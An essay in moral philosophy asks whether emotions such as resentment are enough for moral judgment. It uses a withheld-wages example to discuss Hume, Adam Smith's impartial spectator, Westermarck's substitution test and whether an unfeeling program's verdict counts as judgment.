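# Is Moral Emotion Enough for Moral Judgment? Resentment, Impartiality and Machine Ethics

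## What is the difference between resenting an injury and judging it wrong?

Moral emotions are the feelings, such as resentment, gratitude, guilt and indignation, with which people respond to their own conduct and that of others. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act or a person is right, wrong, good, bad, or deserving of praise or blame. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over how the two are related. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgments consist in emotions, express them or depend on them. The Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith gave this view its classic form, and Edward Westermarck, a Finnish student of comparative morals, defended a version of it early in the twentieth century. Rationalists trace moral judgments to reasoning instead. Both camps have to deal with the fact that people feel most strongly about injuries to themselves and people close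 to them, while a moral judgment should hold no matter who was hurt. Explaining Westermarck's account of what makes an emotion moral, the primatologist Frans de Waal called gratitude and resentment "too egocentric to be moral" in *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2003). On this view, a feeling becomes moral only when it concerns how people in general ought to be treated, rather than just how one is treated oneself.

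### The wage case

Ana works on a building site. She has done her week's work, and the foreman has the money to pay her. On Friday he hands out everyone else's pay but keeps hers because he thinks she can't risk complaining.

Ana is furious. She wants her wages, and she would also like to see the foreman suffer. Her friend is angry too and brings her groceries for the week, for which Ana is grateful. A stranger to both Ana and the foreman overhears the story on a bus, gets angry and calls it a disgrace. The foreman's brother owns a share in the firm and would lose money if Ana brought a claim. He feels little and says his brother did nothing wrong, although last year, when a client held back a payment to him, he called it theft. The local labour office uses a program to review pay disputes. It compares the timesheet, the contract and the payment record, and marks the withholding as wrongful.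 In this example, the program feels nothing.

Ana's anger is resentment, which is anger at someone for an injury, primarily an injury to oneself. Resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that an act shows. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that someone who treads on my hand by accident may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I resent only the second in the full sense. If a bank error had delayed Ana's wages, she would be just as short of rent, but she would have nothing to resent the foreman for. Gratitude responds to good will in the same way. Groceries that a driver left at Ana's door by mistake would feed her equally well, but she is grateful to her friend because the friend meant to help.

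Revenge is harm that an injured person does in return for the injury. Ana would take revenge on the foreman if she let down his van's tyres for what he did to her. But she can resent him without taking revenge, and might want only her money and an apology.

The stranger feels indignation, which is anger at a wrong as a wrong, whoever suffered it. Strawson first describes indignation as resentment on behalf of another, then adds that people can also feel it on their own account, provided they are capable of feeling it for someone else. So Ana is probably indignant as well as resentful. Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, draw a similar distinction but divide anger into three kinds: personal anger at harm to oneself, empathic anger at harm to someone one cares about, and moral outrage at the breach of a moral standard. Ana, her friend and the stranger fit these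 descriptions in turn, though the stranger's anger could be empathic if the story has made her care about Ana. How she looks and what she reports feeling would not settle which it is. O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010), in *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, doubt that any measurement of the anger itself can separate personal anger from outrage, so experimenters have to change the conditions that provoke it, for example by making the victim the participant in one group and a stranger in another.

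### Where the verdict parts from the feeling

A moral judgment is a verdict that a person can get wrong, argue for or take back. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, notes that the term covers judgments that an act is wrong, that a person deserves blame for it, that someone has a bad character and that an outcome is bad. One of these judgments can be correct when another is not. If the foreman had misread the timesheet through no fault of his own, keeping the money might still be wrong even though he was blameless.

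Resentment and the judgment that an act was wrong can also occur separately. Suppose a court had ordered the foreman to withhold the money to cover one of Ana's debts. When she learns this on Monday, she withdraws the accusation, but she may well stay angry at him until Wednesday. Plenty of anger involves no accusation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) objects on this ground to psychological theories that don't distinguish moral judgment from gut reactions in general, since people do not regard everything that angers them as wrong. In the original story, Ana could also forgive the foreman ten years later and still judge that he had wronged her. On Strawson's account, to forgive is partly to give up the resentment. It does not mean deciding that the act was all right, because then there would have been nothing to forgive.

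Resentment, though, involves thought as well as feeling. Drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how cooperation evolved, Kauppinen suggests that resenting a partner differs from merely being frustrated with him because the resentful person assumes that the partner would be just as upset if their places were reversed. If that is right, Ana's resentment already contains a thought about what foremen and workers may expect of each other. An indignant person assumes that anyone, or at least any member of the group, would feel the same. Resentment would then be partway to a moral judgment, which makes it harder to say exactly what is still missing.

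Three properties are usually proposed to mark the difference. A verdict is disinterested if it does not depend on the judge's own gain or loss. A disinterested judge can still be very interested in the case, as the stranger on the bus is. The brother's verdict is not disinterested, because he stands to pay. Impartiality also requires that the verdict not depend on the judge's ties to any of the parties. Ana's friend has no money at stake, so her anger is disinterested in the financial sense, but it is not impartial if she would not have minded the same treatment of a worker she disliked. Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined informed bystander with no stake in the case, is a device for reaching this standpoint.

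Impartiality alone requires little. By the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, a person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect when their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. This definition excludes one influence but doesn't specify which others should be present, so a coin toss satisfies it. In an example from the same entry, someone tosses a coin to decide who gets an heirloom already promised to one of the candidates, which is impartial but ignores the promise. An arbitrator who tossed a coin between Ana and the foreman would likewise favour neither of them but would ignore the week's work.

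Generality means that the verdict holds for every case that is alike in the relevant respects. The brother fails this test too, since he called a withheld payment theft when it was his. Generality is distinct from impartiality, though many writers conflate them; the Encyclopedia.com article *Impartiality* gives "treat like cases alike" as the most common description of impartiality. The stranger, with no ties to anyone in either case, might condemn the foreman today and, out of boredom, excuse identical conduct tomorrow. She would be impartial between the parties both times, but her verdicts would not be general.

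### Enough for judgment, or required for it?

Two claims about emotion are easy to confuse. The sufficiency claim is that anyone who has the right emotion thereby makes a moral judgment. The necessity claim is that no one can make a moral judgment without having that emotion or being disposed to feel it.

The sufficiency and necessity claims are converses, and different people would refute them. Someone who has the emotion but makes no judgment would refute the sufficiency claim. Ana on Tuesday is an example, since she is still angry about a deduction that she now accepts as legitimate. Her case has no bearing on the necessity claim, which concerns people who judge, because on Tuesday she is not judging the foreman. To refute the necessity claim, we would need someone who had never been able to feel resentment or indignation but still judged that the foreman did wrong. Someone who merely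 feels nothing at the moment is not enough. The stranger, hearing her tenth such story in a week, may condemn the tenth foreman by rule and without anger, and Ana may be calm ten years on. Both could still be people in whom such things normally arouse anger, which the necessity claim as stated allows for.

The sufficiency claim also depends on which emotion is meant. Ana's lingering anger counts against the claim if the emotion is resentment. If it is indignation, the claim holds but is nearly trivial, because being angry at a wrong *as a wrong* already includes judging it wrong. To make a substantial claim, a sentimentalist has to describe the emotion without including the judgment, which is much harder than it sounds.

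Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, attributes to Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer the argument that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and that the best or only explanation is that moral judgments are made of emotions. Eggers objects that the argument shifts between two senses of "sufficient". In the strong sense, a person cannot be in the emotional state without making the judgment. In the weak sense, emotion can alter a judgment in combination with other causes, as when a foul mood makes the stranger harsher on the foreman than she would otherwise be. Eggers argues that Prinz and Sauer end up defending only the weak thesis, which is a claim about influence. Pölzler, in *Moral Judgements and Emotions*, similarly distinguishes four empirical claims: that emotions occur together with moral judgments, that they influence them,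 that they are causally sufficient for them, and that they are causally necessary. Evidence that emotions accompany or influence moral judgments does not show that they are causally sufficient or necessary for them.

Eggers also argues that emotion could be necessary for moral judgment without being part of it. If people without normal emotions did turn out to judge badly, the reason might be that applying a rule against harm takes some understanding of what hurts, which they lack. A rationalist could accept that finding. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, defends rationalism outright. He finds no compelling evidence that mere feelings are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment, though he thinks emotion can help by drawing attention to facts about what someone did and what came of it.

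### Cause, ingredient or source of knowledge

Even where people agree that emotion matters to moral judgment, they may mean that it causes the judgment, that it is part of what the judgment is, or that it is how we learn what is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as logically independent positions. (It lists one more, on which the moral facts themselves depend on human sentiments. That concerns what would make the stranger's verdict true, and can stay in the background here.)

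On the causal view, the stranger hears the story, gets angry, and concludes from that anger that the foreman did wrong. The relevant anger is about the case itself, not irritation left over from, say, a late bus. Some of the best-known experiments did manipulate leftover feelings of that kind, but Kauppinen reports that their results have not replicated well. He also describes a rival account on which the verdict comes before the anger. The stranger quickly and unconsciously works out that the foreman intended to keep what he owed, applies an unconscious principle to reach a verdict, and then gets angry. Anger and verdict would appear together on either account, so observing them together is not enough to show which account is right.

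The second view makes emotion an ingredient of the judgment, in one of two ways. In the first version, to judge that the foreman did wrong is, at least in part, to have a negative attitude towards what he did, and the words "that was wrong" express this attitude much as "the sun is shining" expresses a belief. In the second, the judgment is a belief about emotions, for instance that the foreman's conduct merits resentment. An unfeeling judge could not have the attitude but might hold the belief, as a person with no sense of humour can believe, on good grounds, that a film is funny. Eggers warns against combining the ingredient view with the causal one, because if anger causes the judgment, the judgment cannot simply be that same anger.

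Emotion may also be a source of knowledge. A clerk who has processed short pay packets for years may see nothing wrong with Ana's until her anger makes him look again. Kauppinen notes that some philosophers treat emotion as our most basic access to value, while others reply that natural selection shaped our emotions for reproductive success, so we have no reason to trust them on moral questions. Even if emotion is a source of knowledge, it does not obviously follow that every judge must have it. One person may learn that a stove is hot by touching it, but others can learn the same thing from that person or from a thermometer.

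### Four combinations

Feeling and impartiality can vary separately, and the wage case has an example of each combination.

| | Partial | Impartial |
|---|---|---|
| **With feeling** | Revenge: Ana lets down the foreman's tyres for what he did to her | Indignation: the stranger is angry at the wrong, whoever suffered it |
| **Without feeling** | Cold self-interest: the brother clears the foreman because a claim would cost him money | Unfeeling impartial evaluation: the program marks the withholding as wrongful, whoever the parties are |

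The labels name the clearest case in each box. Ana's friend belongs in the "partial and feeling" box, though she wants no revenge of her own, and real people move between boxes within an afternoon. Still, the grid shows that taking away the feeling does not take away the bias, since the brother is perfectly calm and still biased.

The dispute about machines concerns the fourth combination, unfeeling impartial evaluation. Everyone can agree that the program returned the right answer about Ana's wages and still disagree about whether that answer is a moral judgment or only a correct sorting of pay records. Impartiality cannot settle this, since the coin is also impartial and unfeeling. Unlike the coin, the program responds to the work done and the contract signed, and a rationalist may think that enough of this would make it a judge. Strawson's essay suggests a reason for doubt. He describes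 an "objective attitude", in which one sees another person as someone to manage, treat or train, in one's own interest or in society's. People who take this attitude can feel fear or pity but not resentment, and to the extent that they take it, they stop seeing the other person as a morally responsible agent. An evaluator capable only of this attitude might identify conduct to prevent without ever blaming the foreman for it. However, Strawson was writing about human beings who temporarily set aside their ordinary reactions, and applying his account to something that never had them is a further step.

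## How does Adam Smith's impartial spectator turn resentment into a moral judgment?

Ana could call the foreman her enemy or call him vicious. Hume treats these as two different languages in *Conclusion*, the last section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Someone who calls another person an enemy or a rival speaks "the language of self-love". He expresses feelings that arise from his own situation, and his listeners need not share them. Someone who calls the same person vicious or depraved expects every listener to agree, so he has to leave his private situation and choose a point of view he shares with them. The stranger on the bus would learn something about Ana from hearing that the foreman is her enemy, but could agree or object if she called him vicious.

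Hume thinks that only humanity, a concern for what is useful or harmful to people in general, can support this second language. Ambition and vanity are often stronger, but he excludes them because what serves one man's ambition does nothing for another's, and an ambitious man is indifferent to nearly everyone alive. Humanity is the same in everyone and extends to everyone, including a tyrant in a distant country or century.

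### The common point of view

On Hume's theory, we care about strangers' interests through sympathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume raises an objection to his own theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we esteem the same qualities equally in China and in England. Esteem therefore seems to come from something other than sympathy.

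Hume answers that we correct our feelings much as we correct our eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, but he doesn't rank the servant above Brutus, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus at the same distance. To judge a person's character, we sympathise with that person and with the people who have dealings with him, since only their interests look the same to every observer. Hume's reason for this is largely practical, since people who each judged from their own position could hardly hold a conversation. Ana's friend would therefore have to consider how a man like the foreman affects everyone who works for him, including the worker she dislikes.

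Feelings don't always follow the correction, and Hume says that when they don't, we correct only our language. When we blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed nearby, we mean that the historical crime would provoke equal disapproval if it were equally close. A verdict can then go beyond what the judge feels at the moment, although it is still measured by feeling. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, disputes the usual reading that we even out our moral sentiments by using our imagination, at least for the *Enquiry*. He argues that Hume cannot consistently hold this view, because Hume also holds that we automatically feel the same degree of moral sentiment towards every instance of a given trait.

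On either reading, Hume explains how many people can share a verdict, but resentment plays a small part in his explanation. He says that vice displeases us, that this displeasure produces hatred, and that a desire to see the hated person miserable accompanies the hatred. His friend Adam Smith made resentment central to his own account.

### Imagining the other person's situation

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy, gratitude and anger. He argues that our senses never take us beyond our own bodies, so even when our brother is on the rack, we can grasp what he suffers only by imagining what we would feel in his place. Imagining this gives us a similar but weaker feeling. The stranger on the bus imagines working all week and then watching the others collect their pay.

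The stranger responds mainly to Ana's situation. A smile or a sad face can draw a little sympathy from an onlooker before he knows the cause, but anger usually doesn't. Smith observes that if we see a man raging and don't know what provoked him, we tend to side with the people he is threatening, because we can see their danger but not his injury. If the stranger had first seen Ana shouting at the foreman through the site fence, she might well have sided with the foreman. She can share Ana's resentment only once she knows what happened, which is why the spectator has to be informed as well as impartial.

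### Propriety

The stranger can now compare what she feels with what Ana feels. If the two match, Ana's anger seems to the stranger proper, or suitable to its cause; if they don't, it seems improper. Smith says that to approve of someone's passion is to observe that we entirely sympathise with it, just as to approve of an opinion is to adopt it. The stranger can go along with Ana's fury at being singled out, but couldn't if Ana were just as furious about wages that arrived an hour late.

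The spectator judges the foreman's motive in the same way. Smith's spectator lets everyone pursue their own happiness more eagerly than other people's. Smith says that in the race for wealth a man may run as hard as he can, but if he jostles a competitor or throws him down, the spectators stop indulging him, because the other runner matters just as much to them. A foreman who bargained hard over the weekly rate would be competing fairly. This foreman has kept the pay for work already done, from the one worker he thinks can't complain. The stranger can easily imagine wanting the money, but she cannot go along with his taking it from Ana.

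Smith admits that we sometimes approve without feeling anything. We may think a joke is good without laughing because we are in a grave mood or distracted. He replies that we have learned from experience which jokes usually make us laugh, so even this approval ultimately rests on sympathy. The stranger who condemns her tenth foreman without anger would be in the same position. This reply does not cover someone who has never laughed at anything, so Smith seems committed here to the necessity claim.

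### Merit and demerit

So far the stranger has judged whether feelings and motives suit their causes, but not yet whether the foreman deserves anything. Smith calls the quality of deserving reward "merit" and the quality of deserving punishment "demerit". He explains merit through gratitude, which prompts us to reward, and demerit through resentment, which prompts us to punish. An act therefore appears to deserve punishment when it appears to be a proper object of resentment, meaning that an impartial spectator would share the resentment.

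Dislike could not take the place of resentment, which is already tied to a particular act, as the idea of desert is. Someone who merely hated the foreman might be pleased to hear that he had fallen ill. Smith points out that a resentful person isn't satisfied by such news, or even by seeing the offender punished for some other crime. She wants him to suffer for what he did to her, and to be sorry for it.

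Smith says the sense of demerit combines a direct antipathy to the agent's motives with an indirect sympathy with the sufferer's resentment. The sense of merit likewise combines sympathy with the agent's motives and sympathy with the beneficiary's gratitude. In both cases, the spectator judges the motive first. Unless the spectator rejects the foreman's motive, she can't share Ana's resentment of him, however badly off Ana is as a result. The table applies this to two versions of the wage case, to the groceries, and to Smith's example of a man who gives someone an estate because they happen to have the same name.

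| What happens | Agent's motive | Feeling of the person affected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreman keeps Ana's pay because she can't risk complaining | The spectator rejects it | She shares Ana's resentment | He deserves punishment |
| The foreman keeps the pay because a court ordered it | The spectator goes along with it | She pities Ana but doesn't share her resentment | He deserves no punishment |
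| The friend brings groceries to help | The spectator goes along with it | She shares Ana's gratitude | The friend deserves reward |
| A rich man gives Ana an estate because she has his name | The spectator finds it foolish | She shares little of Ana's gratitude | He deserves little reward |

Westermarck, who later built his own theory on this link between moral emotion and retribution, described the second kind of case differently. In a lecture presented in Pipatti's (2023) *Foreword to Edward Westermarck's Lectures on Adam Smith*, Westermarck imagines watching one person hit another who gave him cause. The observer may sympathise with both the motive for the blow and the pain of the man who received it, and Westermarck says the final judgment comes from weighing the two. Smith is stricter about resentment. He says that if we fully adopt one side's resentment in a quarrel, we can't enter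 into the other's. We may feel some compassion for a murderer on the scaffold, but none of his anger at the judge. So the stranger may be sorry that the court order has left Ana short of rent without sharing her anger at the foreman.

Conduct can be bad without calling for resentment. If the friend had kept her groceries to herself, the stranger might think less of her. But the friend would have done Ana no positive harm, and Smith holds that spectators go along with resentment only against people who do or attempt such harm.

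### Resentment on behalf of the dead

People who hear of a murder feel resentment on behalf of the victim, who can no longer feel any himself. Smith explains that we imagine ourselves in the dead man's place and feel what we suppose he would feel if he were still conscious. He calls this an "illusive sympathy" and thinks it is the source of the belief in ghosts who demand vengeance. We also do this with the living, as when we blush for a rude person who isn't ashamed of himself. The spectator can't be copying the other person's feeling in such cases, because the other person doesn't have it.

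According to Smith, the stranger has to know how angry Ana is to approve of her anger as proper, because the stranger is comparing Ana's feeling with her own. But the stranger can judge that the foreman deserves punishment without knowing anything about Ana's feelings, as long as the stranger's resentment would correspond to Ana's *if* Ana resented what he did.

Suppose that after years on building sites Ana has come to regard short pay as normal, and shrugs. The stranger may be just as indignant with the foreman as before, and may even think Ana has too little spirit. The stranger could be equally indignant if Ana were too frightened to be angry, or had already forgiven the foreman. The verdict on the foreman no longer depends on Ana's state of mind, as it would if the stranger's indignation were only a fainter copy of her anger.

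### Bringing anger down to the spectator's level

Smith says the spectator can go along with each passion only at a moderate level, and most people's resentment of private injuries is stronger than that. He calls this excess fury. Less often, resentment is too weak, which he calls insensibility or want of spirit.

The spectator has only imagined the injury, so her anger is weaker than the victim's. If Ana wants the stranger's approval, she has to restrain her anger to a level the stranger can share. Smith applies the same limit to the injured person's words and gestures, and to the penalty she wants. Bystanders entirely approve when none of these goes beyond what they feel themselves. He thinks this restraint is so difficult that we admire people who manage it.

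Ana demands her wages, an apology and a fine, and the stranger would be glad to see her get them. It is less clear whether the stranger would support her letting down the van's tyres. Smith allows that bystanders will support the injured party "even for vengeance within a certain degree", but he gives no formula for the degree. If Ana burned the van, though, the stranger would start to imagine how things looked to the foreman, who would now have something to resent. Smith says that excessive resentment itself becomes an object of resentment. He needs no separate rule against revenge, because the stranger is now imagining the foreman's position just as she earlier imagined Ana's.

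In Smith's account, the impartial spectator approves of resentment only when it is directed at someone whose motive she rejects and is no stronger than she can share.

### An observer who gets angry

Smith's spectator is therefore impartial and has feelings. He calls her an "indifferent" bystander, meaning that she takes no side beforehand. When she hears of a crime she is angry, and she rejoices when the criminal is punished. In the grid of four combinations, she belongs with the stranger on the bus, not the program at the labour office. She corrects Ana's resentment with her own, which she feels from a position that gives nobody's self-love special weight. Smith even denies that nature left us to discover by reason that punishment protects society. He thinks we approve of punishment immediately, by instinct and for its own sake.

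One passage seems to fit this account less well. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* (2019) quotes Smith's praise for a man who resents great injuries more from a sense that they deserve it than from fury, and who "like a judge, considers only the general rule". Such a man may feel very little when he applies the rule. But the rule is about how much vengeance each offence is due, and on Smith's theory people's sense of what is due comes from the resentment that spectators can share, so the rule's content still depends on feeling.

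AdamSmithWorks makes the stronger claim that a person who felt no resentment of injustice would be morally tone-deaf. It also asks why people who never felt resentment or indignation would care whether others got justice. That is a fair question about motivation, but it doesn't show that such people couldn't tell just from unjust.

Smith's account supports the sufficiency claim better than plain resentment did. He can explain that Ana's leftover anger on Tuesday was not a judgment because no spectator who knew about the court order could share it. But once the stranger has rejected the foreman's motive and felt resentment on Ana's behalf, Smith thinks she already regards the foreman as deserving punishment, with no further step from feeling to verdict. He has also described the stranger's emotion without using the word "wrong", as a substantial sentimentalism requires. Two objections test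 whether that description is good enough.

### Can the spectator be prejudiced?

People learn what to be angry about from the people around them. Suppose everyone on the bus has grown up thinking that labourers like Ana are lucky to be paid at all. A passenger with no stake in the firm or tie to either party may then find her anger absurd. He is impartial between Ana and the foreman as individuals, but he has absorbed a prejudice against people in her position.

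Smith devotes a whole part of his book to how custom and fashion influence moral approval, so he knew about the danger. His own ranking of crimes may illustrate it. He considers theft worse than breach of contract, because a thief takes something we possess, while a person who breaks a contract only disappoints us of something we expected. Rights that rest on other people's promises come last in his ranking. Ana has earned her wages but not received them, so by this ranking the foreman has committed one of the milder injustices. The foreman's brother called it theft when a client held back a payment to him. Disinterested spectators from different societies could feel quite differently about whether a week of finished work already makes the money Ana's.

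Smith has two replies, and both depend on the spectator being something other than the crowd. He believes everyone tends to judge people by how things turn out. Everybody accepts the maxim that luck should not affect blame or credit, but almost nobody's feelings conform to it. A man whose good plan failed by accident therefore tries to see himself as he *ought* to appear, and as he would appear if people's sentiments were fair or even consistent. Smith adds that the "more candid and humane part of mankind" make the same effort on his behalf. People can thus notice when their feelings conflict with a principle they accept, and correct those feelings.

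The second reply comes from passages that AdamSmithWorks quotes, in which Smith says that we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that we have to become impartial spectators of our own conduct to satisfy this desire. Even if everyone on the site cheered the foreman for saving money on Ana, he would still have reason to ask whether he deserved it.

These replies help with some prejudices. The passengers who laugh at Ana would probably be furious if someone kept their own sons' wages, and they can be brought to see the inconsistency. But this argument will not persuade a man who sincerely believes that labourers are owed less and would accept the same treatment if he were one. The foreman who ignores the cheering must consult an imagined spectator instead, but he learned on that same site what such a spectator would feel. Smith also does not want every irregularity of feeling removed.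 He thinks it fortunate that we resent harmful acts more than harmful intentions, because otherwise every court would become an inquisition.

### Is the account circular?

If we define the right verdict as the one an impartial spectator would reach, and an impartial spectator as someone who judges rightly, we learn nothing about either, because the definitions are circular.

Smith can avoid this circle by describing the spectator in non-moral terms. She knows what happened, has nothing to gain or lose, has no tie to Ana or the foreman, and imagines the situation of each. We could check all of this before hearing her opinion. The two-part analysis of demerit isn't circular either. It requires her to disapprove of the foreman's motive before she can share Ana's resentment, but for Smith, disapproving of a motive means failing to sympathize with it, and she can do that without first judging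 that the foreman did wrong.

Smith does not always keep to such a plain description. He says that the resentment we feel for the murdered man is the resentment we imagine he "ought to feel", and that a criminal deserves punishment when every "reasonable" man is ready to share the resentment against him. If "ought" and "reasonable" are moral terms here, the account is circular again. We could take them to mean only what an informed person in that position would normally feel. That avoids the circle, but it does not exclude the prejudiced passenger, whose reaction is normal where he lives. To exclude him, we might also require the spectator to be candid, humane and equitable, but each of these requirements brings her closer to being someone who judges rightly. Answering the first objection therefore exposes the account to the second. The same choice faces anyone who defines right and wrong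 by an ideal observer, as the American philosopher Roderick Firth did in 1952, or who takes the spectator as a model for a machine.

Smith says in a long note that his inquiry concerns "a matter of fact" and not a matter of right. He asks on what principles a weak and imperfect creature such as man actually approves of punishment, not on what principles a perfect being would. Pipatti reports that Westermarck read the impartial spectator mainly as a factual account of what people feel when they watch others from an uninvolved position. On this reading, the charge of circularity poses little problem for Smith, because he can explain how the stranger comes to condemn the foreman without defining the correct verdict. But he also has no basis for saying that the stranger is right and the prejudiced passenger wrong if both are uninvolved and know the facts.

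Smith often writes as if he could say such things. When a man kills someone by accident and without negligence, Smith calls the anger of the victim's family perhaps natural but "no doubt most unjust". As a report of fact, this can only mean that informed bystanders would not share the family's anger. If it means that they would be right not to share it, his psychology of spectators doesn't explain why.

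## What did Westermarck think makes an emotion moral?

In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck (1932) called Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* the most important contribution any British thinker had made to moral psychology, mainly because Smith emphasised gratitude and resentment. But he did not think one spectator's feelings could be correct and another's incorrect. When someone is angry by mistake, for instance at a man who didn't commit the offence, the belief behind the anger is false, but the anger itself is neither true nor false. Westermarck therefore thought a science of ethics could only study people's moral consciousness as a fact.

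Ana, her friend and the stranger on the bus are all angry with the foreman, which leaves the factual question of what makes some of this anger moral. Westermarck first worked out his answer in *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08), a long comparative study of moral customs. According to *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*, the 1932 book largely reformulates and explains the theses of the earlier work.

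### Two families of retributive emotion

Westermarck uses the term "retributive emotion" for both hostile feelings towards a cause of pain and friendly feelings towards a cause of pleasure. The cause must be a living being, or something the person takes for one. He calls all the hostile feelings "resentment", so he uses the word for much more than anger at an injury to oneself. He calls the friendly feelings, which include gratitude, "retributive kindly emotion".

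| | Non-moral | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile, towards a cause of pain** | Anger, which is sudden, and revenge, which is more deliberate | Moral disapproval, or indignation |
| **Friendly, towards a cause of pleasure** | Gratitude | Moral approval |

Westermarck groups the emotions this way because of what they do. Resentment helps an animal get rid of a danger and kindliness helps it keep a benefit, so natural selection can explain both. Moral and non-moral resentment also look alike. A morally indignant person looks angry, and Westermarck thinks she is. He even says that without the desire to make wrongdoers suffer, we would no more condemn a bad man than a poisonous plant.

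The psychologist William McDougall objected that no special emotions lie behind moral judgments, since admiration, fear and disgust can all prompt them. Westermarck agreed that many emotions can prompt a moral judgment, but he was asking which emotions gave people the concepts of right and wrong. A passenger might condemn the foreman because his manners disgust her, but we also feel disgust at a heap of dirt without blaming it.

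### From moral words to moral emotions

In his earlier work, Westermarck says that moral emotions differ from related non-moral emotions by their "disinterestedness, apparent impartiality, and flavour of generality", a sentence de Waal quotes. In the 1932 chapters that define the moral emotions, he names only disinterestedness and impartiality, though Pipatti's account of the theory also lists generality. Westermarck writes only of a "flavour" of generality, and someone can be indignant without having formulated a rule that covers every similar case.

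Westermarck rejects a simpler definition of moral disapproval, as resentment that follows a moral judgment. Many moralists held that we first see that an act is wrong and then become indignant at it. Westermarck thinks this definition explains nothing, because nobody could have made moral judgments unless somebody had first felt moral emotions. The stranger may well get angry because she recognises what the foreman did as a kind of theft. But on Westermarck's view, "theft" became a word of condemnation only because people disapproved of taking other people's things.

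Westermarck uses moral judgments as evidence about moral emotions. Suppose Ana says that the foreman did wrong, and someone asks how this differs from saying that he hurt her. Westermarck thinks she can only answer that she would say the same if he had done it to anybody else in similar circumstances. Even an egoist who calls acts good when they please the person who performs them applies this standard to other people as well as himself. So moral concepts contain the notion of disinterestedness. Since these concepts are generalisations of tendencies to feel moral emotions, Westermarck concludes that people must feel those emotions disinterestedly.

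A rationalist would accept what Westermarck says about Ana's answer but deny that moral concepts come from emotions. A sentimentalist could also resist his conclusion, because disinterestedness might enter only when people generalise. People need to talk to one another, as Hume stressed, and that would give them a reason to adopt a disinterested vocabulary even if their feelings stayed as partial as before. So Westermarck needs some further reason to think that the feelings themselves are disinterested, and his account of custom is partly an attempt to give one.

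### The substitution test

Westermarck treats disinterestedness as one form of impartiality. If I call an act wrong, I imply that it would be wrong whether it hurt my friend or my enemy, and whether my friend or my enemy did it. This gives him a test for an emotion, which we can call the substitution test. We imagine that the judge's relation to the parties changes while the parties' relation to each other stays the same, and see whether the judge would still feel the same way.

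Ana has to imagine that she is a passenger on the bus, hearing about a worker she has never met. The foreman still owes the wages and still picks on the person who can't risk complaining. If Ana would still be angry, her anger is moral as well as personal; otherwise it is only personal. Her friend has to imagine the foreman doing the same thing to the worker she dislikes. The brother has to imagine that he owns no share in the firm and isn't related to the foreman. He would probably then condemn the foreman, since he called a withheld payment theft when he was the one waiting for it.

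Ana's anger may well be weaker when she imagines herself on the bus. Her disapproval has to survive that change of position, but it doesn't have to be as strong. Westermarck says it would be absurd to blame someone for expressing moral indignation just because she is also the victim, and that in practice we let victims be even more indignant than an impartial spectator would be.

The relation between the parties has to stay the same, because what they owe each other can depend on it. Ana's friend may think that friends ought to bring each other groceries in a bad week, and that strangers have no such duty. She passes the test if she thinks the same about friendships she has no part in. So she can be impartial in Westermarck's sense and still believe that people have special duties to those close to them.

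The test also applies to feelings about one's own conduct. Westermarck says that a gambler may be vexed with himself for losing, as he may be for cheating. He would hardly care if someone else had lost the money, so his vexation at losing is not remorse, which is moral disapproval of oneself. Westermarck thinks that people who judge their own conduct almost always imagine an impartial outsider judging them.

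The program at the labour office would pass easily, but Westermarck designed the test to separate moral emotions from other retributive emotions. Passing it doesn't make a result a moral emotion when there was no emotion involved.

### Why apparent impartiality is enough

Hardly anyone performs this test before getting indignant, and many people would fail it. Westermarck therefore requires only that the person tacitly assumes her feeling is impartial, or even just that she doesn't know it is partial.

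Westermarck gives the example of a man who condemns the killing of a member of his own tribe but praises the killing of a member of another. The man's feelings depend on which tribe he belongs to. He does not hold the general principle that killing a fellow tribesman is bad and killing an outsider is good, whatever tribe the killer comes from. If he did, he would have to praise an outsider who killed one of his own people. Westermarck says we can still hardly deny that the man's praise and blame express moral emotions.

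This man would fail the substitution test, because as a member of the other tribe he would condemn the killing he now praises. But he has never imagined this, and his feelings seem to him to be the ones the killings deserve. The test is whether a feeling would survive the change of tribe, but Westermarck decides what counts as a moral emotion by whether the person takes it for granted that it would.

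Westermarck has a good reason to use a looser standard, because he wants to describe the moralities that people have actually had. On the stricter standard, a slave-owning society would have had no moral views about slavery, only preferences it mistook for moral views. Westermarck says instead that a rule may begin in the selfishness of powerful men but becomes a moral rule once people lose sight of that selfishness. He thinks even the people who suffer under such a rule usually accept it. As evidence he cites William Marsden, who wrote that a poor man among the Rejang of Sumatra never thought his own life as valuable as a rich man's. A colonial writer's remark is weak evidence of what poor men privately thought, especially if they depended on the rich.

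Under this lower standard, if the foreman's brother knows that he would condemn a stranger for doing the same thing, he is only defending his own interests in moral language. Oddly, if he has never noticed the inconsistency, his verdict counts as moral, though partial. The same goes for the passengers who grew up thinking that labourers are lucky to be paid at all. Smith wanted to say that such people were judging badly, but Westermarck can only say that their disapproval would stop counting as moral if they realised it was partial. He thinks this does happen, and that people who reject their society's morality often do so because they have become convinced that its impartiality is an illusion.

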